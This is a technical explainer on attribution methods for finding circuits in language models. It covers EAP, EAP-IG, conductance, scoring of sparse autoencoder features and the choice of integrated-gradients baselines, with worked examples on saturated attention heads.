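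At k = m the blend is the clean prompt, so with m = 1 the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Later versions place the points differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted end and omits the clean one, while *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints of the intervals. The extra passes take little time on a small model. Scoring GPT-2's 32,491 edges on 100 examples took Zhang and Wang 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG.

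After averaging the scores over many pairs of prompts, Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the logits, because keeping the n highest-scoring edges often leaves fragments, such as a head with no outgoing edges. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node it comes from. They use absolute scores because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit without them would misdescribe the model.

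This greedy search guarantees that every node's output reaches the logits, but not that every node receives an input. The search may add a head because of its strong edge to the logits, then run out of steps before adding any edge into the head. A pruning step removes nodes without an input. Removing one node can leave others without an incoming or outgoing edge, so the pruning repeats until every remaining node has both.

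To test the circuit, the researchers run the model on the clean prompt and intervene on every edge outside the circuit. Each node receives the sum of a current output for every incoming edge in the circuit and a stored corrupted output for every other incoming edge. The current outputs can differ from those of an ordinary clean run, because earlier nodes have received some corrupted information too. If b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, b′ its performance on corrupted prompts and c the circuit's performance, then

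faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

On the subject–verb agreement task below, GPT-2 Small scores 0.16 on clean prompts and −0.16 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scores 0.12 therefore has a faithfulness of (0.12 + 0.16)/(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.875. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 Small.

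### Why KL divergence needs a path

A logit difference requires a right and a wrong answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more general objective that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p_j is the probability that the unaltered model gives to token j, and q_j is the probability after some change to the model or its input, the divergence is

D = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

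D equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. Patching an edge and measuring D shows how much the edge matters to the model's predictions, whatever the task.

EAP cannot estimate this effect because it takes its gradient on the clean prompt with nothing patched, where q and p are the same. The derivative of D with respect to the logit of token j is q_j − p_j, which is then zero for every token. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by other derivatives, so every edge gets a score of exactly zero. Syed and colleagues knew this and used only task-specific measures with EAP.

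The problem resembles saturation, but it arises at the output and affects every component. D is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so a very small change in any direction barely changes it, while a full patch can raise it greatly.

The model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the clean prompt, so the KL divergence between them has a nonzero gradient. For example, if the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 on a blend, the derivative with respect to the logit of "Mary" is −0.3. EAP-IG therefore works with KL divergence, although the last of its five points is the clean prompt, which contributes nothing because the gradient there is zero.

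### Conductance, the exact path attribution

The EAP-IG formula resembles IG's but lacks the completeness property. IG can multiply an average gradient by a total difference because its variables move from baseline to input at a constant rate. When the embeddings move at a constant rate, the activations inside the model generally do not. A head's output may change rapidly near the start of the path and then hardly at all.

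Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had already worked out how to extend IG to internal quantities. They define the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part of the inputs' IG attributions that flows through y:

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

The second derivative measures how y changes with each input along the path. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(b), because the chain rule splits each input's gradient among those units.

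In this form conductance is awkward to compute, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler equivalent. The sum of (x_i − b_i) ∂y/∂x_i over all the inputs is just dy/dα, the rate at which y changes along the path. Therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

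A program can approximate the integral by multiplying the gradient at each point by the change in y since the previous point, then adding up the products.

The EAP-IG formula for the same unit is

(y₁ − y₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

where y₀ and y₁ are the values of y at the two ends of the path. (The direction here is from baseline to input, so the sign is the reverse of the edge formula's.) Conductance averages the product of the gradient and the rate of change, while EAP-IG multiplies their separate averages. The gap between the two is the covariance of the gradient and the rate of change along the path. It disappears if either one is constant. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the EAP-IG integral "misspecified" for this reason, but consider it a reasonable approximation when the activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

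A saturating attention head does not change at a steady rate. Let y = σ(d) be the weight on token A in the two-token head, with d rising from 0 to 8 along the path, and let the rest of the model compute F = y². The gradient of F with respect to y is 2y. The true change in F is 0.9997² − 0.5², or 0.749, and conductance gives exactly that, because all the influence passes through y. For EAP-IG, the average of 2y along the path is

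2 × (1/8) ∫₀⁸ σ(u) du = (1/4)[ln(1 + e⁸) − ln 2] = 1.827

Multiplying by 0.4997, the total change in y, gives 0.913, which is 22 per cent too high. The table shows both calculations for each quarter of the path.

| Part of the path | Rise in y | Average gradient of F | Contribution to conductance | Contribution to EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.3808 | 1.434 | 0.5258 | 0.1791 |
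| Second quarter | 0.1012 | 1.891 | 0.1885 | 0.2362 |
| Third quarter | 0.0155 | 1.984 | 0.0307 | 0.2479 |
| Last quarter | 0.0021 | 1.998 | 0.0043 | 0.2496 |
| Whole path | 0.4997 | 1.827 | 0.7493 | 0.9128 |

Over the last quarter of the path, y barely changes, so that quarter explains almost none of the change in F. EAP-IG still gives it the largest contribution, because it weights every part of the path equally and the gradient is highest there. Even so, the result is closer to the true value than EAP's, which uses a single gradient at the clean end and comes to 0.4997 × 1.9993, or 0.999.

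Using more points does not remove this error. With five points placed as in Hanna et al., EAP-IG gives 0.956 and the conductance sum gives 0.877. As the number of points grows, EAP-IG approaches 0.913, while the conductance sum approaches the true value of 0.749.

EAP-IG can even give a score with the wrong sign. Suppose F = 1.6y − y², which rises until y reaches 0.8 and then falls. F increases by 0.050 from the start of the path to the end. But y passes 0.8 after only 17 per cent of the path, so the gradient is negative for the remaining 83 per cent, and EAP-IG gives a score of −0.113.

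Dhamdhere and colleagues warned of a related problem with internal influence, which is the average gradient alone. If a unit falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals the unit, the average gradient is +1 even though the output falls. Multiplying by the total change, as EAP-IG does, corrects the sign in this case, but it isn't enough when the gradient changes sign along the path, as the example above shows.

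Using conductance for edges would mean replacing the product of averages with

∫₀¹ (da_u/dα) · ∂L/∂r_v dα

The forward passes on the blends already compute a_u at every point except the corrupted end, and the procedure runs a pass there anyway, so this needs no extra passes. Arora and colleagues regret that recent benchmarks of gradient attribution have not included conductance. Without such comparisons, it's hard to tell how much the shortcut worsens EAP-IG's results on real circuits.

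### Results on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching in GPT-2 Small. For each method, they used the greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 edges if no smaller circuit was faithful.

Indirect object identification is the John and Mary task, except that the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name. In the other tasks, the corrupted prompt changes a profession, a year, a capital city, whether a noun is singular or plural, or a category member.

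| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | EAP-IG circuits compared with EAP circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | A John and Mary sentence | "Mary" | No clear gain; both level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "she", the stereotyped answer | No clear gain; both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | A number above 41 | About 0.1 higher for small circuits |
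| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Albania" | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" or another plural verb | Much higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | "gems" or "gemstones" | Much higher, and the gap grows with size |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because of pruning, as it selected many heads without any edge into them. Pruning removed EAP's entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges. At 1,000 edges, it left 807, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP also scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, although a faithful circuit for this task needs that edge. Misjudging very few edges can therefore cause a large gap in faithfulness.

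On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit was only about halfway to full faithfulness. Circuits built from activation patching did not reach full faithfulness either. Hanna and colleagues caution that a circuit can perform well by leaving out heads that normally work against the right answer, and the faithfulness score would not reveal the omission.

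Activation patching was clearly better on indirect object identification. Its circuits quickly passed 0.8 when the objective was the logit difference, but it had no such advantage with KL divergence. It also did better on gender bias, but only for circuits of up to 500 edges.

The researchers repeated the comparison of EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG did better wherever they could see a difference. However, they tested only 100 examples per task and no very small circuits, so the results are less informative about the circuit sizes that are easiest to interpret. In benchmark results for Llama 3.1 that Arora and colleagues reproduce, EAP does slightly better than EAP-IG on average.

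### Better circuits without better estimates

EAP-IG's gains may come from averaging gradients, which could give a better estimate of the effect of patching each edge. Hanna and colleagues tested this on the same six tasks, with mixed results. The correlation between EAP-IG scores and true patching effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and where it was, the improvement was tiny compared with the remaining error. EAP's ranking of all edges by absolute score also agreed better than EAP-IG's with the ranking from activation patching.

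These measures can disagree because they depend on different edges. Most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter to any one task, but together they dominate both an average error and a rank comparison that counts every pair of edges equally. The correlation reported here depends mainly on the few edges with very large effects. It also ignores overall scale, so a method that overestimated every effect by 22 per cent would still have a perfect correlation.

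A circuit depends on the edges at the top of the ranking. Hanna and colleagues counted how many of the n highest-ranked edges each method shared with activation patching. EAP-IG shared more than EAP only when n was below about 50. They conclude that EAP-IG does better because it scores the most critical edges correctly. This fits the subject–verb agreement result, where one edge made a large difference.

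But agreement with activation patching cannot be the whole explanation, since circuits built from the true patching effects were not always the best. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit at about 250 edges overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but was far less faithful. Overlap with circuits found by hand is also an unreliable guide to faithfulness. For indirect object identification, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90 per cent of the known components had a faithfulness of zero. This weakens Syed and colleagues' case for EAP, which rested on recovering known circuits.

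Zhang and Wang note that activation patching changes one component at a time, whereas EAP-IG moves everything together, so its scores include the effects of components on one another. This helps to explain the mismatch. They describe a version that blends the activations directly, but blending the embeddings also moves every component at once, so the estimation error would remain even with infinitely many steps. IG could exactly recover the effect of patching a single head only by moving that head alone, which would require a separate set of passes for every head.

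Moving everything together may help in finding circuits, because the faithfulness test also changes thousands of edges at once. Patching the two duplicate heads from the previous section one at a time would give both a score of zero, so a circuit built from those scores could leave out both. A path that moves them together gives each a nonzero score. This plausibly explains why EAP-IG finds better circuits on some tasks, but Hanna and colleagues did not test it.

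Earlier work on image models also found that the method that best predicted the effect of removing a single filter was not the best at identifying which filters a network uses. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an image classifier. The drop in the classifier's score correlated at 0.92 with activation times a single gradient, 0.79 with conductance and 0.49 with internal influence. They then used each method to choose a few filters for telling image classes apart. With five filters, conductance gave 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for activation times gradient.

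Path averaging doesn't always predict the effect of removing several units together better than a single gradient does, though. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier and predicted the effect by adding up the neurons' scores. Conductance and a single gradient had almost identical errors. The researchers measured the output before the final softmax to avoid saturation, which made prediction easier for a single gradient than it would be in a saturated head. They warn against expecting the same result elsewhere.

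None of these experiments isolates attention saturation. Hanna and colleagues motivate EAP-IG with a loss that is flat at the clean activation, but a loss can be flat for many reasons. The edge that EAP missed on subject–verb agreement leads into an MLP, so its score doesn't depend on a softmax in the component it enters, although the gradient still passes through attention in later layers. A more direct test would compare the two methods on edges into the queries and keys of saturated heads, and separately on edges into those heads' values. If saturation explains the gains, they should appear mainly on the query and key edges.

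## Scoring sparse features

An EAP-IG circuit can show that an early MLP feeds a later attention head, but not what information passes between them. Heads, MLPs and most single neurons each take part in many unrelated computations. To get units that are easier to interpret, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. IG can score these directions, called features, in place of whole components.

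### Features and error terms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Each feature i has a fixed direction v_i of length 1 and a strength f_i that is never negative. The vector b is constant, and the error term ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of the error and the sum of the feature strengths, so most features are zero on any given token. In Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, one feature is active on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse", and another is active on female-related words in biographies of women.

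Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for this model: one for the embeddings, and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, which makes about 620,000 in all. On average, about 1,900 of them are active at a token.

The reconstructions capture between 83 and 99 per cent of the variance in the activations, but even a small error can matter. The SAE for the MLP output in layer 2 captures 99 per cent, yet replacing that output with its reconstruction damages the model's predictions 12 per cent as much as deleting it. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each error term as a node alongside the features. This keeps the decomposition exact, so inserting the SAEs leaves the model's output unchanged. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its score measures how much of a behaviour the features don't account for.

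Testing features one at a time by activation patching would take a forward pass for every feature that differs between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports roughly 10,700 to 31,100 such features per example in Gemma-2 2B, counting only residual-stream features. A dataset of 300 pairs would need about 3 to 9 million forward passes.

### Averaging gradients along a feature's path

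The quantity that Marks and colleagues want to estimate is the result of activation patching, which they call the indirect effect. For a node a, meaning one feature or error term at one token position, it is

IE(a) = m(clean run with a set to a′) − m(clean run)

where m is the output of interest and a′ is the node's value on the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the corrupted one is "The teachers", m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). A feature with a large effect carries information about the subject's number that the model uses to choose the verb.

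Where attribution patching uses a single gradient from the clean prompt, the IG version averages the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE_IG(a) = (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂a at αa + (1 − α)a′, for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

Marks and colleagues use N = 10. Their points include the corrupted end of the path and omit the clean end.

Computing a feature's gradient takes some care. A program obtains the error term by subtracting the reconstruction from x. If the gradient passed through that subtraction, raising a feature would lower the error by the same amount, and every feature would get a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to the features. The result is equivalent to a simple formula:

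∂m/∂f_i = v_i · ∂m/∂x

One backward pass gives the gradient for x, and a dot product with each direction gives the gradient for each feature.

Nodes that don't depend on one another, such as the features of a single sublayer (an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream after a layer), can share passes. Interpolating all of a sublayer's features and error terms together moves the activation x in a straight line between its corrupted and clean values. This path is the same for any SAE, so the choice of SAE affects only how the credit is divided among the features and error terms.

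Completeness then holds within each sublayer, so with enough steps the scores add up to the effect of patching the whole sublayer at every position. For the residual stream after any layer, this total is m on the corrupted prompt minus m on the clean one, because later layers have no other input. Adding scores from several layers would count the same effect more than once.

### Which softmaxes the path crosses

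EAP-IG recomputes the whole model from blended embeddings, so every head's attention pattern can change along its path. Interpolating an activation instead changes only the computation after it. For example, if the path interpolates the residual stream after layer 2 of Pythia-70M (counting from 0), heads in layers 0 to 2 keep their clean attention patterns, while heads in layers 3 to 5 recompute theirs from the blended activation. Those later heads can pass through the steep part of the softmax along the path, so a feature that supplies a later head's query or key can get credit even if that head is saturated on the clean prompt.

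For features in an attention layer's own output, the integration path doesn't pass through that layer's softmax, because the softmax comes before the interpolated value. The same is true of ATTATTR.

Interpolating the activation also avoids the error that costs EAP-IG its completeness, because the activation moves at a constant rate by construction.

The drawback is that the sublayers need separate passes, so the compute required grows with the model's depth as well as the number of steps. Setting the activation in layer 4 to a fixed blend overwrites the effect that any change in layer 2 would have had on it. Moving both at once would therefore remove from layer 2's scores all the influence that runs through layer 4. Scaling attention in every layer together has the same problem. Hanna and colleagues found the method with separate passes slower than EAP-IG and about equally good at finding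 circuits.

Features within a sublayer still affect one another's scores. Suppose two features in an early layer each add 4 to the score difference in the two-token head on the clean prompt, and both are absent on the corrupted prompt. As before, moving all the attention from B to A adds 3 to the logit difference, and everything after the head is linear. The table shows the predicted fall in the logit difference when the features take their corrupted values.

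| Method | Each feature alone | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true effect) | 0.053 | 1.499 |
| Single gradient on the clean prompt | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| IG with both features moving together | 0.750 | 1.499 |

Either feature alone is enough to keep the head nearly saturated, so patching one has little effect. IG gets the joint effect right and splits it equally between the two features, but 0.750 is far too high as an estimate of the effect of patching one. As with the duplicate heads, the shared credit is more useful for finding a circuit, because a threshold of 0.1 would drop both features under either of the other methods.

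### How closely the estimates match exact effects

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching effects in Pythia-70M, using 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. They plotted each feature and error term at each position but did not report correlations. The single gradient was accurate for most nodes. Its errors were mainly in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where its values were too small. IG was much closer there, so they used it for their circuits.

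Saturated attention would produce this pattern. A feature in the first MLP can influence the answer through five more layers of attention. After the last layer, only a final normalisation separates the residual stream from the logits, so a single gradient should do well there. Underestimates are also the error that a saturated softmax causes on the clean side.

But later MLPs and normalisation steps also make the response nonlinear, and early features pass through more of those too. In the first MLP, only five features are active at a token on average, and the reconstruction captures 97 per cent of the variance. Patching one feature can therefore be a large step, which makes a straight-line estimate less reliable whatever the source of the curvature. Recomputing only the softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues did for queries and keys, would show how much of the error comes from attention.

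### From scores to a circuit

The agreement prompts follow templates, so a given position has the same role in every prompt. Marks and colleagues therefore treat a feature at two positions as two nodes and average each node's score over the examples. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across examples, so they sum a feature's scores over all positions before averaging over texts. When a text has no corrupted partner, they replace a′ with zero.

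The circuit includes every node whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value. A feature that helps on half the examples and does equal harm on the others may average to zero and be left out.

Edges need separate scores. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, the score is

IE(u→d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u′ − u)

with u′ the value of u on the corrupted prompt. The derivative ∂d/∂u treats all nodes between u and d as constants, so it measures only the direct influence of u on d. When d is an error term with hundreds of components, a naive program would need a backward pass for each component. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing ∂m/∂d first and then differentiating its product with d, which takes two backward passes in total.

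The edge score uses both derivatives at the clean prompt, without averaging along a path. If u supplies the keys of a saturated head and d is a feature of that head's output, ∂d/∂u includes the softmax's slope, which is close to zero. In the two-token example, if one upstream feature accounts for the whole score difference of 8, its true effect is about 1.5. IG would give the feature a node score of about 1.5, but its edge into the head would score only 0.008. For several of their circuits, Marks and colleagues kept nodes above 0.1 and edges above 0.01. At those thresholds, the feature would stay in the circuit but lose its edge to the head. A missing edge into an attention layer is therefore weak evidence that no influence passes along it.

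### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four sentence types in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B. In the simplest, the prompt ends at the subject, as in "The parents". The others require agreement within a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), or across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

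To measure faithfulness, they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value at that position, instead of its value on a corrupted prompt, so a score of 0 corresponds to averaging out every node. They then averaged out the circuit and kept everything else. They call the resulting score completeness, but it is unrelated to the IG property of the same name. Completeness should be close to 0, because a high value would mean the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

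| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE nodes needed to explain most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| SAE nodes to remove before performance disappears | A few | A few |
| Neurons to remove for the same effect | Hundreds | Thousands |

The comparison favours features partly because some SAE nodes are error terms, each of which is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes the same problem in a Gemma-2 2B circuit for agreement across a relative clause, where ablating the residual error nodes completely destroyed performance. A small circuit can therefore be faithful even when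 much of the information it carries is uninterpreted.

Marks and colleagues scored features and neurons with the same method, so these results show the advantage of features over neurons but not of IG over a single gradient. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early nodes respond to particular words and the held-out prompts contain different words from those used to find the circuit. In Pythia-70M, the excluded part includes the first MLP and the early residual stream, where IG had improved the scores most.

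Circuits small enough to read explain much less of a model's behaviour than larger ones. Marks and colleagues labelled the features in two circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, one with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one with 223 nodes in Gemma-2 2B. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. Features that mark the clause's boundaries help carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2 2B also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on any singular phrase inside it. In each model, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85 per cent of their features.

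### Editing a classifier

Removing a feature with a high score should change behaviour, and Marks and colleagues tested this on a biased classifier. They trained it to separate professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender. With Pythia-70M, its accuracy for profession on a balanced set was 61.9 per cent. They used IG scores to find a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, and to 93.1 per cent after further training on the original biased data. Removing the same number of random features left accuracy at 61.8 per cent.

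In Gemma-2 2B, removing 43 features raised accuracy from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent, and further training raised it to 95.0 per cent. Some high-scoring features were active mainly on the token that marks the start of the text. Marks and colleagues could not interpret these features and left them in place.

### Larger models

Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, so work on feature circuits in larger models mostly uses SAEs that others have released. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published SAEs for all layers and sublayers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. Marks and colleagues used these for their Gemma circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of path-averaged score to measure the effect of setting each feature to zero on garden-path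 sentences, whose opening words suggest a wrong reading. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies the formulas of Marks and colleagues to Gemma Scope features of MLP outputs.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with eight features for each dimension of the activation. They found circuits from 300 pairs of prompts per sentence type, tested them on 40 held-out pairs, and let error terms enter the circuit if they scored highly enough. With IG scores, SAE features still gave smaller circuits than neurons, so the advantage seen in Pythia-70M carried over to a model more than 100 times as large. But this advantage shrank greatly when they counted neurons inside the MLP instead of the dimensions of its output. *RelP* (2025) reports that, on agreement, a method needing only one backward pass finds feature circuits about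 as faithful as those from 10-step IG.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes each error term on the clean prompt and holds it at that value instead of scoring it as a node. This keeps uninterpretable nodes out of the circuit, but the model can still use the information in the errors throughout the test. The feature scores would also not account for the full difference between the prompts, since part of that difference lies in the errors.

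IG scores features individually, and selecting them by a threshold on those scores ignores how well they work together. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead learns a mask that switches features on or off, optimised to preserve task performance with the features that remain. It reports smaller circuits that recover more of the logit difference, both on agreement and on detecting errors in dictionary keys. Choosing features jointly may therefore matter more than improving the gradients when selecting a compact circuit.

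Transcoders take a different approach to the nonlinear parts of the model. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP's whole mapping from input to output, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the attribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one at the same token as

activation of the earlier feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

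The dot product is the same for every prompt, so there is no gradient to average. When the connection runs through attention, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, freezes the attention weights at their values for the prompt. The scores then bypass the softmax, so its saturation cannot shrink them. Features that matter only because they affect where a head attends get no credit through that head.

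## Choosing the baseline

IG explains the difference between two states of a model, and the choice of baseline determines which difference that is. The formula multiplies each part's average gradient by x_i − b_i, the part's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. A part with the same value in both states therefore gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) ask which features made the model predict A for this input rather than B, its prediction at the baseline.

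*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the problem with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level and the baseline are both zero, IG attributes none of the predicted high risk to blood sugar, although such a level would be fatal. In an image classifier, they found that a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution even when they make up the object. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

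Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero and the input carries no signal. The first condition is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score exactly zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect its contents. For object recognition, a black image meets both conditions fairly well, but transformers have no equally obvious baseline.

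### What the head does at the baseline

For a saturated head, the most important property of a baseline is where the head attends on it. In the earlier two-token example, the head has a score difference of 8 on the clean prompt. Full attention to A adds 3 to the logit difference, full attention to B adds nothing, and everything after the head is linear.

| Head at the baseline | Score difference | Weight on A | Total attribution to the scores |
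|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated on the same token | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.006 |
| Not saturated | 0 | 0.5000 | 1.499 |
| Saturated on the other token | −8 | 0.0003 | 2.998 |

When the head already attends to A on the baseline, the total attribution is close to zero, even if the head attends to A for a different reason than on the clean prompt. Suppose one upstream feature supplies the whole score difference of 8 on the clean prompt, and another supplies it on the corrupted prompt. Along the path, the first feature's contribution grows as the second's shrinks, so the score difference stays at 8. IG gives the first feature 0.008 and the second −0.008. Yet patching only the first feature's corrupted value into the clean run would reduce the score difference to zero and the logit difference by 1.499.

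A baseline where the head is saturated on B gives the largest total attribution, but some of it goes to features that are absent from the clean prompt. Suppose one feature adds 8 to the score difference on the clean prompt, and another subtracts 8 on the corrupted prompt. Each gets an attribution of 1.499. This reasonably explains why the head chose A rather than B, but it is misleading about what on the clean prompt draws the head to A, because only the first feature is active there.

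With an unsaturated baseline where both features are absent, integrated gradients attributes 1.499 to the first feature and 0 to the second. However, the head already supplies half of A's information at this baseline, so the attribution covers only the other half.

Different corruptions of the same prompt can change a head's attention in different ways. If the second "John" in the John and Mary sentence becomes "Mary", the correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John", and a head that copies the answer may switch its attention from one name to the other. If a third name replaces the second "John" instead, neither "John" nor "Mary" is repeated, and the head may divide its attention between them. Comparing the head's attention patterns on the original and corrupted prompts before running IG shows which case applies.

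### Baselines that need no second prompt

Sundararajan and colleagues used zero embeddings as the baseline for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. In a translation model, they zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. Their text models were not transformers, and the argument is weaker for many transformers because of normalisation. Llama models, for example, divide the residual stream by its root mean square before each layer reads it. Halving every embedding therefore leaves the first layer's input almost unchanged, and that layer keeps its clean attention pattern along nearly the whole path from baseline to input.

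**Padding and mask tokens.** A padding token fills unused positions in a batch of texts, and a mask token replaces hidden words when models such as BERT are trained. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) prefers the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. Enguehard recommends the padding token for models that have no mask token, such as GPT-2.

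ATTATTR uses zero attention weights as its baseline, and for the two-token head it attributes 2.999 to the connection with A. Ouyang and colleagues want a reference output that represents no contribution and is the same for every input. Zero attention weights don't produce one, because other heads and skip connections are still active. Scaling all the heads in a layer together fixes the problem for the other heads in that layer, but not for the skip connection.

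For example, if two prompts both produce a logit difference of 3, and setting one layer's attention to zero changes it to 2 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, the attributions add up to 1 and 4. Completeness holds in both cases, and one unit of attribution still means one unit of logit difference. But the attributions can't be read as shares of the final output, and it would be misleading to say that attention matters four times as much to the second answer without mentioning the different starting points. The objection therefore limits how the scores can be interpreted but doesn't invalidate them. It applies equally to corrupted-prompt baselines, whose outputs also vary from pair to pair.

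ACC++ starts from a baseline of zero attention scores, at which the head attends evenly to all the tokens it can see and its softmax is not saturated. But attending evenly may be as unusual for the head as not attending at all. A head that attends to the first token when it finds nothing relevant never outputs an even average of 20 value vectors, and later layers may respond to that average in unfamiliar ways.

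### Averages and sampled baselines

Averaging over a dataset gives a more typical reference state, but the result depends on what is averaged. Suppose the prompts follow a template, and the two-token head has a score difference of 8 on 90 per cent of them and −8 on the rest. Averaging the attention weights gives a baseline weight of 0.900 on A, so moving to a clean prompt where the head attends to A changes the weight by 0.100. Averaging the scores instead gives a difference of 6.4 and a weight of 0.998, so the baseline is almost as saturated as the clean prompt and the weight changes by only 0.001.

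Expected gradients avoids this by averaging attributions instead of states. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

EG_i = E[(x_i − b_i) × ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i]

where E is the average over baselines b drawn from a dataset and values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A program picks a random baseline and a random point on the path from it, computes one gradient, and repeats. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For the head above, nine baselines in ten contribute nothing and the tenth contributes 0.999, so the expected attribution is 0.100.

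The drawback of expected gradients is sampling noise. In this example, 90 per cent of the gradients carry no information. Sturmfels and colleagues likewise found that expected gradients converged more slowly than IG for the same number of samples. They left open whether slower convergence was acceptable in order to avoid ignoring one colour. Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, mostly by about 2 per cent. Drawing baselines from ordinary text also makes the comparison less specific, since a random text differs from the prompt in topic, grammar and length as well as in the detail under study.

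### The matched corrupted prompt

With a matched corrupted prompt as the baseline, everything the two prompts share cancels, so the attributions explain the effect of one chosen detail. Swapping the two prompts changes only the signs of exact IG attributions, provided F stays the same, because both directions cover the same line. Attribution patching lacks this symmetry because it uses a single gradient taken at one end of the line.

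The same cancellation hides any part that the behaviour needs but the corruption does not change. For example, a feature representing that a name comes next gets an attribution of zero if it is equally active in both versions of the John and Mary sentence.

Pairs are also hard to obtain outside templates. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers have no hypothesis for constructing a pair for many interesting behaviours. When Arora and colleagues had only the original prompts, they used zero activation as the baseline. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature but much more unusual for a whole residual stream.

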